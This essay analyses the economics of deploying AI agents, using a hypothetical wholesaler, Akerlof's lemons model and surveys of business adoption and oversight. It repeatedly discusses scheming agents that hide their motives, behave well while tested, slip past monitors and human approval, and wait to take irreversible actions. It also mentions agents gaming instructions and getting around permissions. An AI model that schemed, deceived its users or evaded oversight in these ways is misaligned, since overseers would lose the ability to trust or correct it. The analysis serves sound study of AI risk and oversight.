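The wholesaler's trial leaves it with a group of agents it can't tell apart. In "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed what can happen to a market when sellers can tell good products from bad ones but buyers can't. His main example was used cars. In a version of his model with dollar amounts, cars are worth anywhere from $0 to $20,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to be sold, but only the owner knows how good a car is.

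Suppose the going price is $10,000. Owners whose cars are worth more than that keep them, so the cars on sale are worth $5,000 to their owners on average and $7,500 to buyers. Nobody will pay $10,000 for them. If the price drops to $7,500, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw too, and the average car on sale is worth only about $5,600 to a buyer. At any price p, the average car on sale is worth half of p to its owner and three quarters of p to a buyer, so no cars sell.

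Real markets rarely collapse completely, but worse products can still drive out better ones, which economists call adverse selection. Suppose some developers investigate their agents' motives thoroughly, which brings their costs to $1.50 an invoice, while others don't and have costs of $0.60. Customers would pay $2.00 an invoice for an agent they knew to be trustworthy and $0.80 for a doubtful one. If half the agents on sale are of each kind and customers can't tell them apart, they will pay at most $1.40. The careful developers lose money and leave. Customers then realize that only doubtful agents remain and pay $0.80, even though they would have paid $2.00 for a trustworthy agent that cost $1.50 to provide.

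Unlike the owner of a used car, the developer may not know how good its product is. But it knows how carefully it has looked for faults, and that is enough for the used-car example to apply. The price premium in the repeat-purchase model doesn't solve this problem, because it depends on customers discovering the fault later.

Customers who never think about an AI agent's hidden motives don't pay less because of them, so the market doesn't shrink. A careful developer gets the same price as its rival but makes less profit. Rapid growth in sales of AI agents therefore doesn't show that customers can tell good motives from bad.

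The closest precedent is probably computer security. In "Why Information Security Is Hard" (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical difficulty does. He applied Akerlof's model to software. Most customers can't tell whether a program is secure, so they won't pay extra for security, and companies can't recover the cost of providing it. He also thought it was often rational for a software company to get to market first and fix its security later, since the company that signs up the most users early may dominate the market for years.

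Software security did improve after that, partly because attacks exposed hidden defects by harming users. In 2001, worms such as Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's software, and in January 2002 Bill Gates told the company's staff to put security ahead of new features. A series of moderately expensive incidents might also expose an AI's hidden motives in time for customers to react. But a patient, scheming AI would avoid causing such incidents until it could gain more from acting than from waiting.

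### The alignment that products need

The argument so far has been that customers pay for the appearance of alignment. Andrew Critch, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more optimistic about customers, but his argument is hardly more reassuring. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he expects industry to get AI systems to do what their users want. *John Maxwell's Shortform* summarizes a podcast interview in which Critch said that what most people call the alignment problem will probably get solved because there is so much money in solving it. Maxwell warns that his summary may be inaccurate, but it fits what Critch wrote.

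Critch scored areas of AI research, by his own account subjectively, on how much they would help to prevent risks on the scale of human extinction and on how neglected they were. A selection of his scores, all out of ten, shows the pattern:

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what users prefer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Staying reliable when conditions change | 1 | 3 | 1 |
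| Avoiding harmful side effects | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Understanding how models reach decisions | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Holding people accountable for what AI does | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Companies need to know what users want to build products and target advertisements, and they can't release a product that breaks whenever conditions change. So Critch expects them to fund research on both problems. He gives these areas such low scores for helpfulness because he thinks progress in them will mostly get AI into use sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on rules for it.

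Industry has less interest in preventing AI systems from harming outsiders. Critch distinguishes accidents, where a system harms the person it works for, from externalities, where it harms somebody else. The wholesaler will complain if the invoice agent pays a bill twice, but may be pleased if the agent disputes every small supplier's invoice because some of them will give up and accept less. Critch thinks the hardest harms to prevent are those that arise when many AI systems interact and no one party is clearly responsible. According to the Future of Life Institute, which produced the podcast, he regards externalities from competing AI systems and their owners as the most likely source of existential risk.

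He separates consumer demand from "governance demand", which is social and political pressure on companies to avoid harming society as a whole. He sees a lot of the work on understanding how models reach decisions as a response to governance demand. This research is the most likely to uncover hidden motives, and he expected it to be well supported by 2030, so his table gives more hope of finding them than it may seem to. But he did not expect customers to be the main reason for that support.

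Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned one step of this argument in the comments. Critch seemed to assume that companies adopt a technology once its reliability reaches some fixed level. If they do, research on reliability makes adoption happen sooner but doesn't make the adopted systems more reliable. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

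Suppose a system scores 2 for reliability and 2 for speed, and both scores rise by 1 a year. If companies adopt it when reliability reaches 5, adoption takes three years. Research that adds 2 points to reliability cuts the wait to one year, but reliability at adoption is still 5. If companies instead adopt it when the two scores add up to 10, the same research cuts the wait from three years to two and raises reliability at adoption from 5 to 6.

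Critch replied that reliability matters so much in decisions about real technology that treating it as the only factor is roughly right. Neither he nor Christiano gave evidence. The wholesaler's formula, which requires a success rate of at least 1 − s/L, supports Christiano's view, because an agent that saves more money can be less reliable and still be worth using. If the saving per invoice doubles from $4 to $8, the reliability threshold falls from 98% to 96%. Neither Critch's model nor Christiano's includes motives as a separate factor, so in both, businesses would adopt a reliable schemer as quickly as a reliable aligned system.

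### What could change the odds

The 300-test example assumes that schemers never make a mistake, but real ones might, because they have to judge correctly every time whether anyone is watching. If each of the 100 schemers gave itself away once in every 1,000 tests, about 74 would get through the trial and make up 11% of the survivors. If they slipped as often as the unreliable agents fail, only five would get through, making up less than 1%. Testing works well against schemers that slip often, and any schemers in use today may well be of that kind. Experiments on hidden misbehavior can help to show how often models slip. Slips may become rarer as models improve, and developers who train away the slips they find may speed this up.

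If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that deception is an ordinary engineering problem, businesses don't need to wait for anyone to understand an agent's motives. A commenter on *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* similarly suggested preventing many of the failures in that scenario with fixed limits on what a model can output. The wholesaler could have its bank reject any payment to an account that a person hasn't approved, which would stop a schemer from diverting money as well as it would stop an honest mistake. This works because the firm can define a bad payment in advance. Defining bad output would be much harder for an agent that writes software or negotiates contracts. Fixed limits also reduce the savings that made the agent attractive.

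Buyers could also pay for a different kind of evidence. Karnofsky lists two lines of research that might produce it. One is examining a model's internal workings instead of its behavior, and the other is building supervision strong enough to catch deception, for example by giving the supervising AI more resources or by auditing random cases with extra care. Suppose one of these methods flags 80% of schemers and wrongly flags 5% of other agents. If the wholesaler rejects every flagged agent, about 570 sound agents, 14 unreliable ones and 20 schemers remain. The share of schemers falls from 14% to about 3%, a reduction the wholesaler could not have achieved by checking for clean invoices, however many it checked.

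If a scheming agent would cost the wholesaler $1 million, a check like this, which cuts the risk from 14% to 3%, would be worth about $107,000. The developer or an auditor could run the check once for each model and spread the cost over thousands of customers. But it would be hard to confirm that the check catches 80% of schemers, because nobody has a collection of known schemers from ordinary commercial training to test it on.

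*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) partly agrees with the view that safety will "take care of itself" because people will spend more on it as they use AI for more important work. The essay says this applies especially to agents, which aren't much use unless they are safe. But markets take time to adjust and safety research takes time to do, while AI is advancing quickly. Customers may start paying for better evidence only after they have handed over the work.

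The most basic objection to the example is that the 10% is made up. A scheming agent needs a goal that lasts beyond its current task, a good understanding of its own situation, and a reason to expect that waiting will help it reach that goal. Critics of the scheming hypothesis doubt that ordinary training produces all three together, and would put the share of schemers near zero. The trial can't settle this disagreement because, with the same 30% of unreliable agents, 300 clean tests multiply the share of schemers by about 1.4 whatever it was at the start, so 10% becomes 14% and 0.1% becomes 0.14%.

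A scheming agent would cost the wholesaler $1 million, so a 14% chance of having bought one means an average loss of $140,000, while a 0.14% chance means an average loss of $1,400. Unreliable agents that pass the trial would cost slightly more than the lower figure, about $1,600 a year on average, because there is a 2% chance of having bought one and it would make about 400 mistakes a year at $200 each.

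## The case that competition makes businesses accept less reliable AI

So far the wholesaler has decided how much risk to take as if it had no competitors, but in practice it also watches what other wholesalers do. Some writers think competition will lower standards everywhere, even if every business would rather wait for agents it can trust, because the businesses that wait will lose customers to the ones that don't. Developers race each other too, but this argument is about how much unreliability the firms that buy AI will accept.

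### The price of holding out

Suppose the wholesaler's customers email to ask for price quotes, and it is considering an agent that would answer them without a clerk checking. Compared with the way the firm works now, a correct quote leaves it $100 better off. A bad one, such as a price below cost that the firm has to honor, leaves it $900 worse off. If V is the gain from a success, L is the loss from a failure and the agent succeeds with probability p, the average gain per quote is

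pV − (1 − p)L

This is at least zero when

p ≥ L/(V + L)

With V = 100 and L = 900, the reliability threshold is 0.90. The earlier formula, 1 − s/L, expresses the same rule. In the invoice example, the firm saved $4 even on invoices the agent got wrong, so a $200 mistake left it $196 worse off, and the threshold is again 196/(4 + 196) = 98%.

Now suppose rival wholesalers let agents send quotes within minutes, while this one still takes a day. Some customers buy elsewhere, which costs the firm an average of $80 per request. Call this cost C. The firm now adopts the agent if the average gain is better than losing C, which means

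p ≥ (L − C)/(V + L)

and the threshold falls to 820/1,000, or 0.82. An agent that gets 86% of quotes right loses the wholesaler $40 a quote. The firm would have turned it down a year earlier, but accepts it now because turning it down costs $80.

The example depends on the $80 figure, which is invented. It also assumes that the firm knows p, that it cares only about the average result, and that adopting the agent saves the whole $80 even if bad quotes annoy customers. Finally, it assumes that every failure costs the same and that the firm pays the full cost. The firm would require more than 90% reliability if one failure could ruin it, and would accept less if it could leave part of the damage to outsiders, whether or not it had rivals.

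The example also doesn't explain how the race starts, because the first firm to adopt the 86% agent loses money. It is stable for every firm to wait or for every firm to adopt, but if they all adopt, each ends up $40 a quote worse off than if they had all waited.

Differences between firms can tip a market from one outcome to the other. Suppose the loss from a bad quote is spread evenly across firms from $400 to $1,000, and the cost of holding out rises in proportion to the share of firms that have adopted, up to $80. The 36% of firms that lose less than about $614 on a bad quote would benefit from using the 86% agent straight away. Their adoption raises the cost of holding out to about $29, which brings total adoption to 70%. That raises the cost again, by enough that all the remaining firms adopt too. Without pressure from rivals, adoption would have stopped at 36%.

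### Selection among firms

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the argument in evolutionary terms in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, a way of passing traits on, and variants that spread at different rates. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three conditions, because developers produce many versions and build on the successful ones, and companies that hand more decisions to AI grow at the expense of companies that don't. Oversight can therefore decline without anyone deciding that it should. He expects the most widespread agents to include some that deceive people or gather power, wherever doing so helps them spread.

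In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AI deceives anyone. They argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. A firm or state that keeps people in jobs AI does more cheaply falls behind. As firms and states replace people with AI, people lose influence over both, even if each AI agent does exactly what its user asked.

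Both works are theoretical, and they support the threshold model only in part. They explain why a firm might give up human oversight it would prefer to keep, but a firm can do that without accepting bad work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the customer may be getting an excellent product.

Lowering the reliability threshold mostly lets in misaligned agents whose misbehavior shows in their records. An agent that games its instructions on 15% of quotes would fail a 90% threshold but pass an 82% one, whereas a scheming agent with a perfect record would pass both. Competition still helps the scheming agent get wider access sooner and with less human oversight, because firms in a hurry shorten the trial and drop the approval step.

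### Letting others go first

The usual reply is that failures hurt the careless firm first. The rival pays $900 for each bad quote it sends. It can't keep losing $40 a quote for long unless investors cover the losses or the whole industry raises its prices. When it runs into trouble, the cautious firm may pick up its customers. Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar account of self-driving cars, in which the careful Waymo outlasted Cruise.

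Waiting also lets a firm learn from other people's mistakes. If what it learns is worth W per quote, the threshold becomes

(L − C + W)/(V + L)

With W = 50, the threshold rises from 0.82 to 0.87, and with W = 80 it returns to 0.90. If the lessons are worth more than the lost customers, a firm with rivals should be more cautious than one without.

But firms seldom publish their failures, and some lessons come only from trying an agent on one's own data. How quickly a failure appears also matters. A bad price quote shows up within weeks, so a cautious wholesaler can see the harm to a careless competitor before losing many customers to it. If the harm takes three years to appear, the careless firm may dominate the market by then. The argument that competition makes firms accept less reliable AI is therefore strongest for slow failures, including the kind that a scheming AI would cause if it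 waited before acting.

### Deploying before the staff are ready

Monte Carlo, which sells software for monitoring data and AI systems, surveyed 260 engineers, architects and managers at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. *New Monte Carlo Research* (Sekuj, 2026) reports that 64% said their organization had deployed agents faster than its teams felt fully prepared to support. Among software developers and engineers, the figure was 75%. Of the engineers and architects who said this, 63% had discovered an agent accessing data or systems they didn't know about, and 36% couldn't switch off or roll back a failing agent within minutes.

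The question was about the staff and tools around the agent, so the result is weaker evidence of a race than it looks. A team can feel unprepared to support an agent whose success rate is well above the firm's threshold. A single survey also can't show that standards have fallen. Sekuj, which sells monitoring, mentions intense competitive pressure, but only as its own comment when explaining why it recommends better monitoring rather than a slowdown.

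Some of the haste may come from inside the firm. Sekuj describes a gap between the leaders who set deployment timelines and the engineers who have to meet them. Where engineers alone were accountable for failures, 70% expected to rebuild much of what they had already shipped, compared with 22% where they shared accountability with leadership. An executive who gets the credit for V while someone else is held responsible for L will use a lower threshold than the firm should, even in an industry with no competition.

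Some people take a survey by Riverbed, which sells network-monitoring software, as evidence that firms buy AI they distrust. The survey covered 1,200 business decision-makers, IT leaders and technical specialists in seven countries (Lagonsin, 2026, *Australian firms see AI IT gains but still demand oversight*). *Companies Are Investing in AI, Despite Trusting It Less* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 63% had increased their spending on AI even as hesitation rose by 4 points.

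Seventy-seven percent of respondents said their organization was hesitant to let AI make operational decisions without human approval. (The headline of Riverbed's press release, which The Agile Brand Guide carried in October 2026, put this more strongly, saying that 77% "require" approval.) Meanwhile, 91% said that returns from AI had met or exceeded their goals. Both can be true, because a firm can make good money from an agent whose proposals a person checks and still think the agent unfit to act alone. Spending measures demand for supervised agents, while the threshold in the quotes example applies to unsupervised ones.

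*Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026), which has the same headline figures, adds that 51% of companies lack enough oversight of how well their agents perform. Such a firm doesn't know p, so it can't apply the threshold. It might keep a person at the approval step, or it might guess. Guessing seems fairly common. *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, which Pogorelec published a month later, reports on a larger survey of 3,600 decision-makers. More than half said that their AI could act on its own, and 87% said that their controls needed to work better.

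### Seventy-five percent in July, 56% in August

If competition were steadily lowering standards, repeated surveys should show more and more firms removing human approval. The technology news site VentureBeat has asked firms several times whether they let agents make some "production changes" (changes to live software) based on automated tests alone, or are building toward that.

| 2026 survey | Respondents | Allow unreviewed changes or are building toward them | Expect to keep human approval | Had an agent pass testing and then fail customers |
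|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | about 67% | not available | 50% |
| July | 108 | 75% | 20% | 49% |
| August | 140 | 56% | 42% | 61% |

The June figures come from VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), and July's number of respondents and failure rate come from a summary by the consultancy Renascence. The rest come from Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026). The July and August figures in the two approval columns exclude firms that don't use autonomous agents, but the June figures may include them.

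The fall from July to August counts against the competitive argument, and it is too big to be chance alone. If about 90 of July's respondents and 118 of August's worked at firms with agents, the 19-point drop would have a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way under random sampling. But both surveys used VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, rather than random samples, and the respondents were different each time. August's group had more respondents with the final say on AI purchases (53%, up from 44%), but that doesn't explain the fall, because the share dropped even further among those respondents, from 88% to 61%.

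The rise from June to July is another reason for caution, because large firms are unlikely to redesign their approval procedures twice in one summer. Some of the movement in both directions probably reflects differences in who answered. In August, 32% of the firms with agents already allowed unreviewed changes for some low-risk work. The other 24% only planned to, and those plans could change. Plumb notes that the data don't establish why firms became more cautious.

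July's results also show that firms whose agents had passed testing and then failed customers were the most likely to be removing people from the process, according to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. The failures evidently didn't deter them, though these firms may just be the heaviest users of agents. A firm that deploys fifty agents will have more failures than a firm that deploys two, and also more reason to automate the checking.

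### Who still reads the approval prompts

Records of how people use agents are better evidence than surveys of what firms intend, and Anthropic has published the most useful ones. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve each action by default. Anthropic found that users let the agent run without manual approval more often as they gained experience, according to a study reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did it in more than 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking every step.

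Anthropic interprets this as users steadily gaining trust, and thinks they still give its models less freedom than the models could handle. That would mean firms are demanding more reliability than they need, the opposite of what the competitive argument predicts, though Anthropic is not a neutral judge. It acknowledges that some users may just be adjusting the settings to their preferences as they learn the product. The experienced group may also have been more relaxed from the start, since people who distrust an agent rarely use it 750 times.

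Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026, users were approving 97% of the agent's requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they were evidently reading those, but many had probably stopped reading the requests.

A check that nobody performs properly isn't worth much. Suppose a reviewer costs h per quote and catches a fraction k of the failures. The reviewer is worth paying for if

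k(1 − p)L ≥ h

If the agent gets 99% of quotes right and a failure costs $900, failures cost an average of $9 a quote. A clerk who costs $3 a quote and catches 80% of the failures saves $7.20. If the clerk catches only 20% after approving two thousand correct quotes, the saving falls to $1.80, less than the clerk costs, and the firm is better off without the check. The firm may then drop the check without lowering its standards, because it has noticed that approval had become a formality.

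Sometimes the vendor makes the decision for the customer. In August Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones, and Anthropic says it did at least as well as manual review in the company's tests. Large companies still had to opt in then, but Anthropic planned to change their default too. Where a default like this takes effect, human approval becomes rarer even though no buyer has weighed V against L.

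Individual habits also seem to matter more than the threshold model allows. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how software developers work with coding agents, asked developers to rate from 1 to 5 how much autonomy they gave agents in each of 11 activities. The ratings varied much more between developers than between activities. Even for testing, 12% supervised the agent closely, and even for planning, 13% let it work independently. If developers were all weighing the same gains and losses, they should agree more about the same activity. However, 70.3% of the variation came from neither differences between developers nor differences between activities, and some of that is measurement error.

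This counts against the idea that firms calculate a threshold and enforce it, but not against Hendrycks's argument, which starts from variation. If the permissive developers get more done, their employers may promote them and copy their habits without setting a policy.

### Companies that went back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting support staff again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant.

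Commonwealth Bank of Australia was quicker to reverse its job cuts. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The finance workers' union objected that calls were increasing and took the dispute to the workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologized and kept the jobs.

Both cases fit the reply that the careless firm suffers first. Each company suffered from its own bad service and changed course, Klarna after about a year and the bank after about a month. But unhappy callers are easy to notice, and the union also pressed the bank to change. Neither company stopped using AI, and an agent had no reason to hide either problem.

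Such reversals seem to be common. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports on a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries by Sinch, a communications platform. In the survey, 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after deploying it, most often because the agent had exposed customer data. The figure was 81% among firms with the most mature rules for governing AI, which probably notice more problems and are more likely to have a way to shut an agent down. The survey shows that many firms later judged that they had deployed agents too early. It doesn't show how much this harmed them, because a rollback could mean anything from a brief suspension to the end of a project.

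### Three reasons to stop checking

When a firm lets an agent work without approval, it may look as if the firm has lowered its standards. It may instead have bought a better agent, or found a cheaper way to undo mistakes. Suppose the wholesaler's agent gets 88% of quotes right. With a threshold of 90%, the firm keeps its clerk. Any of three changes would lead it to let the agent work alone:

| What changes | Success rate | Loss per failure | Threshold | Bad quotes per 1,000 | Average result per quote |
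|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent improves | 93% | $900 | 90% | 70 | +$30 |
| Mistakes become cheaper to fix | 88% | $500 | 83% | 120 | +$28 |
| Rivals adopt, and holding out costs $80 | 88% | $900 | 82% | 120 | −$20 |

A survey question about whether a person still approves the agent's work would get the same answer in all three cases, even though the firm has accepted more risk to keep up with competitors only in the last one. Telling the cases apart would require data on how often agents fail per task and what each failure costs.

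There is some evidence that agents have improved. In an Anthropic study reported by The Greek Courier, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own employees doubled over a few months, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 because people had less to correct.

Mistakes have also become easier to fix, which probably explains some of the change. Anthropic's automated check in Claude Code is meant to block actions that are destructive, can't be undone or reach outside the user's own systems, so the mistakes it misses should mostly be easy to recover from. A software team can also often restore the previous version in minutes. The wholesaler could do something similar by making its quotes binding only after an hour.

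Evidence that firms have knowingly taken on more risk is thinner. The share of firms in VentureBeat's surveys with a failure that reached customers rose from 49% to 61%, but firms that use agents more will have more failures even if the agents are no worse. If failures are independent and equally likely at every firm, 40% more tasks per firm would produce the whole increase. The most suggestive figure is the 36% in Monte Carlo's survey who couldn't quickly stop a failing agent. Those firms had gone ahead without making mistakes easier to fix, and their own engineers said they had moved too fast. The survey doesn't show whether rivals or impatient executives pushed them.

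Cheap recovery protects a firm less if the agent is scheming. The firm can undo a mistake only if somebody notices it in time, and the $500 in the table is an average over unintended mistakes. An agent that was waiting for an opportunity would choose an action that the firm couldn't undo.

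## Is unreliability what holds back the use of AI agents?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect unreliable AI to sell badly, and the competitive argument is about how far rivalry can lower the standard agents must meet. Both arguments depend on the assumption that firms decide whether to use an agent mainly by how often it fails. But a firm with no use for agents won't buy a more reliable one, and a firm that has found a safe way to use an unreliable agent may not pay much for a better one. If many firms are in either position, developers earn less from reliability than the optimists suppose.

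### Ten steps, then a person

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents that organizations had already put to work. Most of the researchers were at universities, and some were at IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They interviewed 20 teams that build agents and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Their main analysis covers the 86 responses about systems in full use or in a pilot. The interviewed teams' agents did jobs such as helping clinicians get insurers to approve treatment, diagnosing faults in computer systems and handling human resources work.

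When respondents ranked five groups of challenges, 38% put "core technical performance", which includes reliability, first. Another 17% put compliance and user trust first, and 3% chose transparency and governance. In the interviews, teams said agents made more mistakes as tasks became more complex, and many teams had to build their own test cases from scratch. Pan and colleagues therefore ask how these agents came into use at all.

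They answer that the teams confined the agents. Six of the interviewed teams let their agents read data but not change anything. One such agent writes a report on a fault and proposes a fix, and an engineer makes the fix. Three teams run agents in a sandbox, a copy of the system cut off from the live one, and transfer the results only after they pass automatic checks. Another team gives its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but admits that the agent can sometimes get around them.

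Sixteen of the 20 teams also fix the order of the work in advance. The insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks, though it can decide how to do each task. In the survey, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five.

The wholesaler's formula, which requires a success rate of at least 1 − s/L, shows why confinement works. Suppose an agent diagnoses faults and only writes reports. If it saves $20 of an engineer's time per fault and a wrong report wastes $25, it needs to be right at least 20% of the time. If it also made the repairs, it might save $40 per fault, but a bad repair could take down a website and cost $20,000, so it would need to be right at least 99.8% of the time.

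Frequent checks help too. The wholesaler lost an average of $24 per dispute with an agent that got each of 20 steps right 95% of the time. Suppose a clerk checks the work after every five steps, at $2 a check, and has the agent redo those steps if anything is wrong. The agent completes five steps without a mistake 77% of the time, so each of the four five-step stages takes about 1.3 attempts on average. Each dispute then needs about 5.2 checks, which cost roughly $10. With the same agent, the wholesaler now gains an average of $30 per dispute. If the clerk catches only 80% of the faulty stages, the gain is still about $10.

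This reduces what the wholesaler would pay for reliability, because developers who sell it are partly competing with their customers' own clerks. An agent that never failed would save $40 per dispute without any checks, so it would be worth up to $40 per dispute if the only alternative were no agent. But the mediocre agent with a careful clerk already brings in $30, so the perfect one is worth only $10 more.

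### The firms that gave up

The main analysis by Pan and colleagues covers only agents in use or in a pilot. It shows that some firms confine unreliable agents instead of refusing them, but it can't show how many firms refuse. If 100 firms tried agents, 70 gave up because the agents failed too often, and 30 kept them under tight control, a study of the 30 would find no refusals.

The sample also leans toward enthusiasts. The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts and at events about agents, and advertised the survey at Berkeley events, in an online course and on social media. They describe their findings as qualitative evidence of how teams work and caution against using them to estimate how common each practice is.

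Respondents could skip any question, so some of the best-known numbers come from few people. Sixty answered the question about steps, 31 the one about evaluation and 29 the one about challenges. The 38% therefore represents eleven people, and the 3% represents one. Even if the 29 had been a random sample, the true share who put technical performance first could be from about 23% to 56%.

The category of core technical performance also covers speed, computing costs and growth in the number of users, so an engineer whose voice agent replies too slowly might have chosen it. Testing and security were in another group of challenges. Pan and colleagues say that 74% of the systems depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could name several methods, and 52% had an AI model judge the output. The 74% may therefore include teams that use human checking as only one of several safeguards.

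The interviews are also more than a year old. The models that teams named, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, have stronger successors, and firms may now let agents take more than ten steps. But weak models don't explain all the caution in 2025. When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research projects, they found agents taking more steps on their own. The builders evidently had models that could run longer but chose shorter limits for real use.

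### What executives say they allow

In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, the magazine's commercial research arm, surveyed 603 business and technology leaders. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *HBR*, an article for Fortune, that only 10% of organizations had considered agents and decided against using them. Half were testing or exploring them, and 9% had fully deployed them.

The headline finding was that only 6% of the leaders fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own. But 43% trusted them with limited or routine tasks, and 39% with supervised or less important work. Like the engineers, the leaders usually responded to doubt by giving agents smaller jobs. When naming their main obstacles to wider use, 31% mentioned cybersecurity and privacy, and 23% the quality of the output.

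Workato and Amazon Web Services sponsored the research. Workato sells software that automates work across a company's systems, and Amazon Web Services sells cloud computing, so both gain if executives believe agents are worthwhile but need better infrastructure. The report says many firms are turning to "enterprise orchestration", a layer of software that connects a company's applications and data, which is close to what Workato sells. These interests are a reason to be wary of the report's figures on infrastructure, though it's less clear why either sponsor would want trust to look so low.

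Some firms limit AI agents very strictly. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that in a May 2026 survey, all wholesale firms, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look things up but not act. Five percent of retailers allowed some actions with a person's approval, and 15% of construction firms gave agents no access at all.

The figures come from *Wholesale Writes the AI Playbook*, a report by the research arm of PYMNTS, a trade publisher that covers payments and sells advertising. PYMNTS surveyed 60 technology executives at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. The percentages would fit a sample of 20 executives per industry, in which case the 5% of retailers is one company. The article sometimes describes what firms allow and sometimes what they "would" allow, so some answers may describe intentions.

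These firms still used AI despite their strict rules. Wholesalers used it for 35 of the 75 tasks in the survey, more than the other two industries, and were the most likely to want semi-autonomous AI within five years. In VentureBeat's August survey, about a third of firms with agents had looser rules and let the agents make some software changes without review. A software change is easier to test and reverse than a shipment of goods.

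### Why firms withdraw agents

The Sinch survey is weaker evidence that business customers reject unreliable agents than it first seems. *Production is where the real story starts* (Sinch, 2026) reports that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down an agent that dealt with their customers, but the question covered only withdrawals due to a "governance failure". About 31% of respondents had withdrawn an agent over leaked personal data, 21% over made-up statements or risk to the brand, 17% because they couldn't trace what the agent had done, and 6% for another governance reason. Made-up statements and risk to the brand therefore account for a little over a quarter of the withdrawals.

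A firm also counts toward the 74% if it has ever withdrawn even one agent. If a firm runs ten agents and each has an independent 13% chance of a rollback, the firm has a 75% chance of answering "yes". The figure may be 81% among firms with the most mature safeguards partly because they run more agents, as well as noticing more failures. Failures could also lead to better safeguards, since a firm that has leaked its customers' data has a good reason to improve them.

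It isn't clear which firms the 74% refers to. Sinch (2026) applies it to all enterprises in its press release, but elsewhere the company applies it only to those that had put an agent into use. Only 62% of the sample had one in use, so if the 74% refers to just those firms, about 46% of all respondents had withdrawn an agent.

Whichever reading is right, few firms were giving up on agents, since 98% were increasing their investment. Rollbacks hardly reduced their confidence either. Of the respondents who felt ready to deploy autonomous agents at scale, 75% had already had a rollback, about the same share as in the whole sample.

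Sinch, which commissioned the survey, sells the infrastructure that carries companies' messages and calls to their customers. It concluded that satisfaction with this infrastructure was the best predictor of success with agents. An independent panel supplied the respondents, but Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) notes that the survey excluded organizations with no plans to use AI in customer communications. The survey therefore left out firms that had considered agents and rejected them.

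### No use for it

Most firms have probably never tried an agent. Government statisticians survey such firms too, although they mostly ask about AI in general.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the US Census Bureau used a set of extra questions to ask businesses why they don't use AI. About 117,000 responded, a response rate of around 10% (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, by Smith, reports the reasons for that state and says its results closely track the national ones overall. Among North Carolina firms that didn't plan to use AI in the next six months, 63% said it didn't apply to their business. About 22% cited a lack of knowledge, about 22% cited privacy or security concerns, and 7% cited cost.

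British firms gave similar reasons in early 2025. In *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a survey of 3,500 firms for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 71% said that having no identified use for AI was keeping them from adopting it or had done so in the past. Sixty percent cited a lack of skills and 23% cited high costs. One retailer found it hard to picture what AI would do in a shop.

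Obstacles of any kind were less common in the June 2026 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), which covered only the previous three months. Among firms with at least ten employees, 41% said nothing had prevented or delayed their use of AI. Lack of expertise was one of the most common obstacles, affecting about 18% of firms with 100 to 249 employees. Cost affected 7% to 14% of firms, depending on their size.

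The European Union's figures look very different at first. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council at the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reports 2025 data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Of the firms that had considered AI and decided against it, 70% lacked expertise, 54% were unsure about the law and 53% worried about data protection. Only 18% said that AI would not be useful to them.

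Eurostat's percentages don't show that European firms are better at finding uses for AI, because they cover only firms that had considered AI and did not use it. These were 11% of all firms in the survey. About 20% used AI, and the remaining 69% had never considered it. A shopkeeper who can't imagine a use for AI probably never considers it, and so raises the American and British figures for "no use" but not the European one.

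### A missing answer

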